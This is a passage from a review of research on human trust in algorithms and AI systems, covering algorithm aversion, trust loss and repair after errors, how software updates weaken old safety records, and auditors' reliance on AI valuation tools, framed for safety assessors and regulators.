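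People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In an experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model that they couldn't change, compared with 71% when they could adjust it by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2. People also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved them by 1.3 on average. Being able to adjust the model improved people's forecasts because more of them stayed close to a good model.

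This is useful to a company that wants its staff to use a good forecasting model, but it should worry anyone who has to judge whether a model is good. In another experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off they had been. Those who had been forced to use the model's forecasts unchanged became less satisfied with the method. Those who had been free to adjust the forecasts did not, even though their results were, if anything, slightly worse. Feeling in control had made them less responsive to evidence of error.

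A regulator who attaches conditions to a permit has similar control. If she reacts as these forecasters did, a trivial condition could make her comfortable with a system that is no safer than before. The analogy is limited because a permit condition can also reduce the danger, for example by keeping cars off freeways.

Showing people how a model works seems to increase their use of it much less than letting them adjust its predictions. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals. About half of them saw charts of how temperature, time of day and other factors changed the model's prediction. The share who chose the model again rose, from 51% to 74%, when people could adjust its predictions. It was 64% among those who saw the charts and 60% among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be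 due to chance.

Transparency may still be useful. Only 180 of the participants faced the choice, and a four-point gap in a group that size is compatible with anything from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise. People also saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and some may have ignored them. Participants with charts made slightly smaller errors too, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect that small.

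### When people prefer the algorithm

Given the evidence above, it is surprising that Logg and colleagues found people relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The effect appeared not only when participants guessed strangers' weights but also in very different tasks. When 215 people forecast songs' positions on the pop charts, the weight of advice was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. When 286 people predicted how much someone would like a potential date, the figures were 0.38 and 0.26.

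Logg and colleagues also described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of whom study judgement, and asked them to predict the outcome. The researchers evidently expected people to dislike algorithms. On average they predicted that human advice would get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but the algorithm's advice got about 0.11 more.

People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on algorithms far too little. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the guesses of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their own guesses about halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved about a quarter of the way towards the person's guess and about a third of the way towards the algorithm's.

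In the experiment that comes closest to safety assessment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 ordinary participants. Both groups guessed a stranger's weight and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. Ordinary participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, while the professionals relied little on either. The professionals were less accurate than the ordinary participants when the advice came from an algorithm, and about equally accurate when it came from people.

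The professionals discounted human advice too, so this result doesn't show a specific aversion to algorithms, although readers often take it as evidence of one. The loss of accuracy is also less certain than it looks. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on sanctions, where it gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 a person would have scored by answering "50%" to all three questions. Ignoring this advice was therefore not obviously a mistake, and on three different events it might have made the professionals more accurate.

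The better-supported finding is that experienced people changed their judgments less in response to outside evidence of any kind. This could matter more than any attitude to algorithms for auditors and regulators, whose job is largely to weigh what other people submit.

### Why the results differ

The experiments in which people could not adjust the model are fairly easy to compare:

| Experiment | The model's rival | What people knew of its errors | Share choosing the model |
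|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Another participant | Nothing | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Oneself | Nothing | 66% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bicycle task | Oneself | Its average error | 51% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline task | Oneself | Its average error | 47% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, maths test task (288 people) | Oneself | Its average error | 32% |

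Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants had seen of the algorithm's performance. Logg and colleagues gave their participants no information about how the algorithm had performed in the past. They point out that in the original aversion studies, too, people who hadn't seen any results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Other researchers have often cited those studies as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, but the studies didn't show that.

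Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment is the alternative. When Logg and colleagues made the alternative the participant's own judgment instead of another participant's, the share choosing the algorithm fell from 88% to 66%, but confidence in the algorithm hardly changed (3.80 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). The share fell because people rated themselves above a stranger. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, but not all of it, because seeing the model err also made people less willing to use it when the alternative was a stranger's judgment.

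People may trust a model less after only reading about its errors, without watching it fail. In the airline task, 66% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they knew nothing about its errors, compared with 47% when they had read that it was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures come from separate experiments that differed in other ways, such as whether they asked for one forecast or 20. But a summary of average error is much closer to what an assessor reads than a series of forecasts with feedback after each.

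The choice of measure also affects whether people appear averse to algorithms. Someone who rates a model's judgement as highly as her own can move halfway towards its advice, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5, higher than usual. If she has to choose between the model's judgement and her own, she will probably choose her own and appear averse. Letting people adjust a model makes the all-or-nothing choice more like taking advice, which may be why it raises use so much. But a forced choice isn't enough to produce aversion. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person, 39 chose the algorithm.

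### What the meta-analyses add

In 2025 three teams pooled experiments that compare reactions to AI with reactions to people. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, in standard deviations. A negative d means people favoured the human.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) reports an average d of −0.21 across 440 effects and about 76,000 participants. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports an average of −0.15 across 287 effects and about 119,000 participants. Both averages are small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human 44% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent.

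The averages also hide a lot of disagreement between experiments. The middle half of the effects that Li and colleagues collected ran from −0.43 to +0.26, so appreciation is common. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, explain the variation by how capable the AI seems compared with people, and how much the task seems to need a personal approach. Independent raters scored each task on both. When Qin and colleagues split the tasks at the middle score, the average d in each group was:

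| | Little need for a personal approach | Strong need for a personal approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred the AI only when it seemed capable and the task seemed impersonal. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasting as an example. People resist AI for diagnosing skin cancer, even though it can match doctors, because they want someone to consider their own case. Even when both conditions held, results varied enough between experiments that a new one could easily find mild aversion.

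Most of the findings relevant to safety-critical systems point towards aversion. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to AI in transportation and public safety than in business, and most negatively to AI with a physical body, such as robots. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI acted by itself instead of advising someone, and 0.20 lower when the task involved moral judgement. Acceptance was 0.48 higher when people believed the AI was more capable than humans, and 0.36 higher when participants had a financial or similar stake in the result.

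Surprisingly, Li and colleagues found no sign that people accepted AI more when its results were reliable. If that held for safety assessors, their approval would have little to do with how well a system works, which would be alarming. But the test was crude, because Li and colleagues classed whole experiments as "reliable" or "not reliable" and compared the two groups. Showing the same people a good system and a bad one would be much more informative.

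Both teams found that responses to AI have become less negative over time, and Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion has nearly vanished in the most recent years. Zehnle and colleagues also found weaker effects in more realistic studies. Li and colleagues found no such difference, but only seven of their 287 effects came from real-world settings. The three meta-analyses draw on overlapping experiments, so they confirm each other less strongly than they would if their evidence were separate.

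A more basic problem is that a negative d needn't mean algorithm aversion. Many of the experiments compare reactions to an AI and a human without establishing which performs better, so the average mixes aversion with justified distrust. The trend over time is ambiguous for the same reason. People may have become less prejudiced against AI, or they may have noticed that it has become much better, in which case their trust has appropriately risen with its trustworthiness.

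### What to expect from an assessor who reads a list of failures

Safety assessors see crash reports and failed tests, the kind of information that turned people against the model in Dietvorst's studies. A system that drives a car also acts autonomously, has a physical body and is used for transportation, all of which are associated with more negative responses. This evidence suggests that assessors will judge such a system more harshly than a human with the same record.

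Some of the findings point the other way. The assessor usually isn't competing with the system, so she has less reason to overrate the alternative out of pride. Emergency braking is an impersonal task, and Qin and colleagues' results suggest that people welcome AI for such tasks if they think it more capable than a human. She also has a professional interest in being right, although the risk of blame may give her a stronger interest in avoiding visible disasters.

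Reading a list of failures probably makes an assessor both stricter and better informed, so it does not necessarily make her judgement worse. Dietvorst's studies each used only one model, so they can't show whether seeing errors helps people tell good models from bad ones. The experiment by Jones and colleagues with always-right and always-wrong assistants suggests that it does, because only participants who learned the right answers could tell the two apart. Some of the assessor's extra strictness is a correction, since people who have seen no results tend to expect far too much of a model.

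Participants in these experiments saw the result of every forecast, so they saw the model's successes and failures in their true proportions. A file of incident reports contains only failures, and the safety assessor has to find out how many miles or patients they came from. Comparing the system with humans is even harder, because nobody reports a human driver's hard braking to the DMV. Assessors who have that comparison may still distrust the system, since people in Dietvorst's studies turned away from the model even after seeing the human make larger errors.

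Suppose one driverless car has had five crashes in 10 million miles and another has had none in 100,000 miles. The first car's rate is 0.05 crashes per 100,000 miles. The second car's record is too short to rule out a rate as high as 3 per 100,000 miles, since a car with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a crash. The evidence for the first car's safety is much stronger, but only the first car has crashed. An assessor who reacts to errors as the forecasters did, and who is bothered more by a first crash than by a fifth, will be drawn to the second car.

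If these habits carry over to official assessment, assessors will be too strict with systems that have long, well-documented records and too lenient with new systems whose failures nobody has had time to record.

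## How trust falls and recovers after errors

We can't say that an assessor overreacts to a failure unless we know how much it should have lowered her trust. That depends mostly on what the failure suggests about its cause, so one failure may justify almost no loss of trust while another that looks like it may justify a very large one.

### How far one failure should lower trust

Suppose a driverless car has failed 20 of 1,000 tests and then fails one more. If the tests are alike and the failures are independent, its estimated failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.1% (21 in 1,001). An assessor who stopped trusting the car because of this failure would be overreacting.

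Now suppose the failure happened in a construction zone. Beforehand, the assessor thought there was a 5% chance that the car had a defect that would make it fail in 30% of construction zones. A car without the defect fails in 1% of them, so the failure is 30 times as likely if the car has the defect. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should multiply the odds of a defect by 30, from 5:95 to 150:95, which is a probability of 61%. Her estimate of how often the car fails in construction zones should rise from about 2.5% to 19%, so a sharp loss of trust is correct.

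Only successes in construction zones should restore that trust. A car with the defect gets through a construction zone 70% of the time, and a car without it 99% of the time, so each success multiplies the odds of a defect by 70/99, or about 0.71. Ten successes in a row bring the chance of a defect back to about 5%. After two failures the assessor would need about 20 successes, and after three about 30. A million clean miles outside construction zones would still leave the chance of a defect at 61%, because the defect doesn't affect how the car drives on an open road. The incidents behind California's 2026 freeway ban on Waymo's taxis involved construction zones, so the company's total mileage is weak evidence of whether it has solved the problem.

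The weak point in this calculation is the 5% starting belief. After the same failure, an assessor who started at 1% should end at 23%, and one who started at 20% should end at 88%, so two sensible people can react very differently to one crash. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) addresses this by repeating the calculation for a whole collection of starting beliefs and using the worst answer. This guards against wishful thinking but makes the assessor stricter, because some good systems will look bad from the most pessimistic starting point.

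### People can react too little to the number of errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people came closer to underreacting to an AI's errors than overreacting, unlike in the studies where people abandoned a model once they had seen it err. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the diagram correctly. The auction's rules meant that their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

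The chance is worth $0.45 on average to someone who expects the tool to work 90% of the time, and $0.25 to someone who expects it to work half the time. People who had seen one error bid $0.27 on average, those who had seen three bid $0.24, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents, when the tool's record implied a fall of about 20. People undervalued the good tool much more than the bad one, so they hardly distinguished between them.

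Some of this caution was reasonable. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do so. Ten examples are also a small sample, but the fall would still be about 17 cents after allowing for that. No group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first error reduced trust. People may lose a lot of trust when they learn that a tool makes any errors, and then pay too little attention to how often it makes them.

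Anthis and colleagues also expected people to punish errors on easy diagrams more than errors on hard ones, but the average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The distinction may matter a great deal to an assessor. An error on an easy case is often better evidence of a defect, because a sound system would rarely make it.

### When distrust spreads

An assessor can't check everything a system does, so she has to generalise from the parts she understands. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) studied how people do this by asking 300 participants to judge whether an AI had correctly named shapes or animals. Half of the items were familiar, such as circles and cats, and half were unfamiliar, either obscure animals or invented shapes. Participants' judgements of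 the unfamiliar items were right about half the time, so they were guessing. The odds that they accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly.

Trusting an AI less on unfamiliar items after it makes errors on familiar ones is sensible if the same weakness causes both kinds of error, for example if the AI handles blurred pictures badly. If the causes are separate, errors on familiar items are not evidence about its performance on unfamiliar ones. A regulator who finds arithmetic mistakes in an AI-written safety report has reason to doubt the report's other calculations, but she has learned much less about the AI's ability to recognise a pedestrian.

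Distrust also spreads between systems. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised from one AI's error to other AIs more than from one human's error to other humans. This is partly reasonable, because copies of a program share its faults, and two companies may have bought the same vision software. But competing products that have only the name "AI" in common may fail for different reasons. An assessor who reacts to the shared name will penalise a careful company for an accident caused by another company's carelessness.

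### Early and late errors

If a system stays the same throughout a test, the order of its successes and failures shouldn't affect the final judgement. It should affect how much trust changes along the way, as a simple formula illustrates. Someone who starts with no idea how often an image classifier errs can estimate its error rate as

(errors + 1) / (images + 2)

If only the first of 14 images is wrong, her estimate of the error rate jumps from 50% to 67% after that image. If only the last is wrong, her estimate rises from 7% to 12.5%. An early error justifies a bigger reaction at the time because there is no good record to set against it, but after all 14 images the estimate is 12.5% in both cases.

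In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw a classifier judge 14 images. Depending on the group, the classifier made either no errors or one, which came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. The difference was much larger for serious errors. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, among people who saw a serious error on the last image.

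Other studies found that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Stated trust fell after both early and late errors, but people followed the advice significantly less only after early ones. Trust and reliance recovered whether the errors came early or late. In the two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023), an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one reduced it less and only temporarily.

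Differences in when the researchers measured trust explain much of this disagreement. Kahr and Kim's teams tracked people's reactions throughout, while Freel and colleagues asked only at the end. By then, people who had seen an early error had since seen 13 correct answers, while those who had seen a late error had seen none. The formula supports a stronger immediate reaction to an early error, but it doesn't explain the low final ratings after a late one.

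People's stated trust in an AI also differs from how much they use its advice. A 2025 student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust higher after an early error than after a late one, as in Freel's study, but gave the AI's advice about the same weight either way. The abstract suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

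The studies still conflict on one point, whether reliance recovers after an early error. In Kahr's experiment it recovered within 14 cases, but in Kim's it stayed low. Kim and colleagues studied a "substantial" error, so the size of the error may explain the difference, though neither experiment tested this. Kim and colleagues also found that the timing of the error mattered little when people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. This fits the earlier evidence that people who can adjust a forecast react less to its errors.

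A late failure should count for more than an early one if the system may have changed. A worn sensor, a software update or a new road layout can make last week's results more informative than last year's. Freel's participants didn't know whether the classifier was stable, so their reaction to a final error was more reasonable than the formula suggests. If the version and conditions are fixed, an assessor should weigh early and late failures equally.

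Freel and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the effect by arranging a system's outputs to "end on a high note". A manufacturer that demonstrates a car to officials usually chooses the route, so it can put a difficult junction first and finish with twenty minutes of smooth driving. Officials can remove that advantage by choosing the order themselves or randomizing it.

### Severe errors

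A severe error can affect an assessor's judgment in two ways. It may reveal a defect, which makes the system less likely to be acceptable. It may also show that a bad system would do more harm than she had assumed, which raises her threshold for approval even if her estimate of the failure rate hasn't changed. A single trust rating doesn't separate these effects. One of Freel's participants wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". The severity of that mistake is a good reason to demand more evidence, but it hardly suggests that the classifier errs often.

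Freel and colleagues conclude that severe late errors are especially damaging when the stakes are high. Military operators who saw a severe error on the last image rated their trust 0.85 points lower than those who saw no error, a statistically significant gap. The gap for social media moderators was 0.55 points and was not significant. But each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the setting itself had no significant effect on trust. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no errors, the evidence that timing and severity reinforce each other also fell short of significance. The results are good evidence that an error's severity affects trust, but weak evidence about whether that effect depends on timing or stakes.

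Every error in the experiment was a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. Regulators usually worry more about the opposite mistake, such as a missed tumour or an unseen pedestrian. Freel and colleagues left out missed dangers because people had responded differently to them in earlier work.

### Apologies, promises and updates

Trust repair is anything done after an error to restore trust, such as an apology, an explanation, a promise or a fix. Pareek and colleagues tested several kinds in the same experiment with shapes and animals. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten, and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, participants read an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing.

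On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals while the AI was making errors. By the end, people who had read about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had read nothing. Those who had read an apology trusted it about 0.3 points more, but Pareek and colleagues don't list that difference as significant. Trust was lowest among people who had read a denial, slightly below that of people who had read nothing.

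All five groups saw equally accurate answers, so the messages alone produced these differences. The update notice raised trust above its original level, although the AI was no better in the last phase than in the first and had got 40% of all items wrong. People who read no message regained only part of their trust, which seems reasonable for a system that had just collapsed without explanation and might do so again.

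*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, a 2025 study from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found no difference between three strategies for repairing trust. Its 68 participants read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. One group also saw the model's confidence scores, another saw an explanation of its abilities, and the third could give feedback. In all three groups, trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later.

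Trust should follow roughly this path. By the formula above, the error raises the estimated error rate from 25% to 40%, and correct answers then bring it down to 20% by the eighth question and 9% by the twentieth. The comparison between strategies is less informative because, with about 23 people per group, only large differences could be detected. Every group also received a repair strategy, so all three strategies may have helped equally or not at all.

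People seem to like explanations. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology and generally preferred those that explained the mistake to routine or sympathetic ones. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people repeatedly rated their trust in a robot during a game in which it broke that trust at one point. Average trust ended at 7.89 among those who heard an explanation, close to its earlier level, and at 6.21 among those who didn't. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant. They trusted the assistant more when it admitted its mistakes, and early admissions tended to work better.

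People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior after an error. TU Dortmund describes a 2026 experiment in which 261 people interacted with a conversational AI that failed. Human-like repair, a category that includes apologies, restored stated trust about as well as explanations did, but significantly more people kept using the AI after an explanation. A company that wants to keep its customers should probably explain the failure, but whether those customers are right to stay depends on whether the fault remains.

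Attempts to repair trust also become less effective as errors repeat. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and responded to each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. By the third mistake, none of these fully restored trust, according to Wadley in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*. Esterwood and Robert worry that people will miss out on robots that have since improved. That would be a real loss, but the participants had reason to lose trust. Someone who has seen two promises broken has grounds to doubt the promises as well as the robot. In the construction zone example, three failures call for about 30 successes, which an apology can't replace.

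### Mistakes and deliberate choices

Some failures happen because a system did what its designers intended. A car may drive close to a cyclist because it didn't see her, or because someone decided it should keep up with traffic. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared reactions to these two kinds of explanation. In the study, 44 students went on simulated military missions behind a guide, either a robot or a human soldier, who was meant to detect explosives. On each mission an explosive went off nearby. On one mission the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak, and on the other that it had chosen the quickest route because time was short.

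Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 on ability, on benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and on integrity:

| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chosen route: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chosen route: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
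| Chosen route: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students forgave a mistake much more readily than a choice, and it made no difference whether the guide was a robot or a human. Every student heard an explanation on both missions, so some of the recovery may have come from the passing of time. But time can't account for why benevolence recovered after one explanation and fell further after the other.

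The students thought better of the guide's ability after it explained that its sensor was weak, which should worry a safety assessor. A guide whose sensor can't detect explosives will lead people into the next one as well. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to hold back any recovery. They suggest that it worked as an apology, or that students blamed the sensor and excused the guide. A regulator can't excuse the guide that way, because she approves it together with its sensor.

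The students' reaction to the deliberate choice is easier to defend. A robot's choice of route reflects its developers' priorities, not motives of its own. A company that accepted this risk for the sake of speed may have accepted others. But a priority may be easier to change than a weak sensor, and an assessor can make the change a condition of approval.

### Repair that adds evidence and repair that only changes feelings

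An assessor can ask how likely a company's response to a failure would be if the system were still defective. If a company would apologise whether or not its car had a defect, even a sincere apology leaves the chance of a defect unchanged at 61%. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent than agents that blamed others, but an apology isn't evidence of intelligence.

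Investigating the cause of a failure can change the odds that the car has a defect. Suppose engineers examine the car and find that a stone cracked its camera just before the failure. To use invented figures, they would find this 80% of the time if the car had no defect and 5% of the time if it had one. The finding divides the odds of a defect by 16, so the probability falls from 61% to 9%. A description of an unfixed defect should lower trust further, however frank it is.

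The gap between feelings and evidence is clearest with denials. Pareek's participants reacted worst to a denial, but a denial is sometimes true. If the car's log and a street camera both show that another driver ran a red light, "it wasn't our fault" is the most useful thing the company can say, and it should restore nearly all of the lost trust. An assessor who reacts as the participants did would think less of that company than of one that apologised warmly and found nothing.

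These experiments show which messages raise trust, but they can't show which ones improve its calibration by helping people tell a repaired system from an unrepaired one. In Pareek's study, the AI recovered regardless of which message people read. A better test, which nobody has yet run, would give two groups the same update notice, improve the AI for only one of them, and measure how soon the other group noticed that its AI hadn't improved.

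### How an update weakens the old record

A software update is the most convincing repair, and often the right one, but it also replaces the system the assessor had evidence about. The 1,000 tests in the first example were run on the old version, and retraining a learned system to handle construction zones may change how it behaves at roundabouts.

Regulators often let an old record count towards a new system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, mention the FDA's 510(k) process, a simplified route to approval for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law similarly requires that a change leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much such a claim is worth. If the old system fails on a known share p of occasions, and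 the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, the highest failure rate she might have to expect from the new one is

1 − c × (1 − p)

If the old system fails once in 1,000 times and the assessor is 99% confident in the update, the worst-case failure rate is 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. It is this high because it assumes that a bad update could fail every time. A little testing rules that out, and after ten clean tests under realistic conditions the worst case drops to about 0.14%. Even a few fresh tests therefore matter a lot, but they are much less reassuring about faults that appear only in rare situations, which ten ordinary tests would probably miss.

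Littlewood and colleagues also concluded that even an assessor who is certain the new system is better may end up too optimistic if she carries over her beliefs about the old one and then adds the new test results. Suppose the old system had an even chance of being perfect or of failing once in 100 times. If the new version passes 500 tests, those old beliefs imply an expected failure rate of about 1 in 15,000. But if the update halved the fault without removing it, a flawed version now fails once in 200 times. That makes it safer, but the fault is also harder to find, so a flawed version is much more likely to pass 500 tests and the correct estimate is about 1 in 2,700.

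After an update, the assessor needs new construction zone tests to show whether the repair worked, and a repeat of the old tests to show whether it broke anything else. The company's record of past updates can also help. If its last 50 updates made nothing worse, the formula used for the image classifier gives a 1 in 52 chance, or about 2%, that the next one will. But this record is useful only if the company tested each update well enough to notice any harm.

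## How financial auditors treat evidence from AI

Most participants in the experiments on errors and trust repair were lay people. Among professional assessors, researchers have tested algorithm aversion most directly in financial auditors. Like a regulator, an auditor has to decide whether to accept a claim from a company that knows more than she does and wants her approval.

The experiments concern complex estimates, which are figures in a company's accounts that nobody can look up, such as the value of a patent. Managers often prefer an estimate that makes profits look higher. Audit firms therefore employ valuation specialists, who produce an independent figure for the auditor to compare with management's. If the two differ, the auditor can propose an adjustment that moves the accounts towards the specialist's figure.

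Audit firms are now building AI systems to do some of the specialists' work. In experiments, auditors have mostly trusted such tools too little, though regulators have worried that they will trust them too much. *Algorithms, Audits, and the Auditor*, a speech from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, describes a chatbot's output as "a really good guess" that the auditor still has to check.

### A bank's loan losses

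*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments when their firm's AI system contradicted management than when a human specialist did, particularly if management had used relatively objective inputs. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. They imagined auditing a bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans that borrowers won't repay.

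The allowance depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm's specialist valued this property lower than management did, which suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that the specialist was a group of valuation experts, and others read that it was an AI system called Amadeus. The specialist's report was identical in both cases, and all the auditors read that their firm considered the specialist reasonably accurate and had approved it.

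The experiment also varied how management had reached its figure. In one version, the bank's loan officers and analysts had updated the property values using their own judgement. In the other, management had applied detailed market data uniformly. The second method left as much room for bias despite looking more objective, because management had used only the two most favourable of three price indices. The bank's managers said they would prefer no adjustment.

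| How management reached its figure | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |
| Market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |

Three of the groups proposed between 71% and 79% of the full $28 million, but the auditors who weighed an AI's figure against management's market data proposed only 40%. The gap in the bottom row is about 0.8 standard deviations, roughly four times the average gap between AI and humans in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis.

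The evidence that objective inputs make the difference is weaker than the table suggests. Commerford and colleagues excluded 29 people who couldn't correctly say who the specialist was or how management had made its estimate. This removed 26% of the group with an AI and market data, compared with between 6% and 17% of the other groups. Uneven exclusions like these can undo the benefits of assigning people at random. When everyone was included, the effect of AI no longer differed significantly with management's method. The safer conclusion is that auditors gave the AI less weight on average.

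### How distrust of a tool becomes leniency

The auditors who discounted the AI were more lenient with the bank, because the evidence against the bank came from the AI. People usually expect a distrustful assessor to be strict.

An auditor can become more lenient in this way without lowering her standards. Suppose, with invented figures, that she accepts an estimate only if she is at least 75% sure it is fair, and starts out 90% sure. A specialist then contradicts the estimate, and she thinks a contradiction is six times as likely if the estimate is unfair. The odds that it is fair fall from 90:10 to 90:60, a probability of 60%, so she demands an adjustment. If she distrusts AI, she may think the same contradiction from a machine is only twice as likely if the estimate is unfair. The odds then fall to 90:20, a probability of 82%, and she accepts the estimate. Her threshold is 75% in both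 cases, so anyone who concluded from her decisions that she had stopped caring about overstated profits would be wrong.

Distrust has the opposite effect when the tool supports the company. Suppose the auditor starts out 50% sure that the company's estimate is fair, and a specialist confirms it. If she thinks this confirmation is six times as likely for a fair estimate as for an unfair one, she ends up 86% sure and accepts the estimate. If she thinks it is only twice as likely, she ends up 67% sure and does not accept it. Distrust of a tool can therefore make an assessor stricter or more lenient, because it moves her towards whatever the rest of the evidence suggests. That evidence will usually favour the company when the company supplies most of it.

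The auditors' ratings of management's evidence support this account. They rated it as better when it rested on market data, whether the specialist was a human or an AI. But a higher rating led them to discount the specialist's objection, and make significantly smaller adjustments, only when the specialist was an AI. Managers can exploit this, since they choose their own methods and can present a biased estimate as a systematic calculation.

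The experiment shows that auditors treated the same evidence differently depending on its source. The case had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that the auditors with an AI reached the wrong one. Management's choice of indices suggests that some adjustment was necessary, but not that it should have been the full $28 million. If the right figure were $14 million, the most lenient group would have been closest.

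### More detail from the specialist

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a fuller explanation would make auditors treat human and AI specialists alike. The 98 participants were audit managers with about seven years' experience. In the case they were given, an insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, but the audit firm's specialist thought it needed $588 million. The disagreement was mostly about how much people would drive after the pandemic. Management expected travel to stay 16% below its pre-pandemic level, while the specialist expected it to stay 10% below.

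Managers who received only a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions proposed an average adjustment of $19.2 million if the specialist was human and $12.8 million if it was an AI. The gap disappeared among managers who also read which factors the specialist had considered in forecasting travel. They proposed an average of $15.7 million if the specialist was human and $16.7 million if it was an AI.

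The explanation seems to have made the auditors more even-handed but not stricter. The average of the human and AI figures was about $16 million with either kind of report. When the report explained the reasoning, the AI gained influence and the human specialist lost about as much. Commerford and Holman suggest that auditors given little detail defer to human experts and discount machines, and that more detail makes them examine the assumptions instead. Auditors who read the detailed report did rate the human's assumptions as more subjective than the AI's, although the assumptions were the same.

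Neither the AI's gain nor the human's loss was statistically significant on its own. Commerford and Holman also counted only differences in the direction they had predicted, which halves the calculated probability of getting such a result by chance. Under the usual two-sided test, a pattern like theirs would arise by chance about 9% of the time, above the conventional 5% cutoff. The gap between human and AI with the brief report is statistically significant by that standard.

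### Algorithms that adapt

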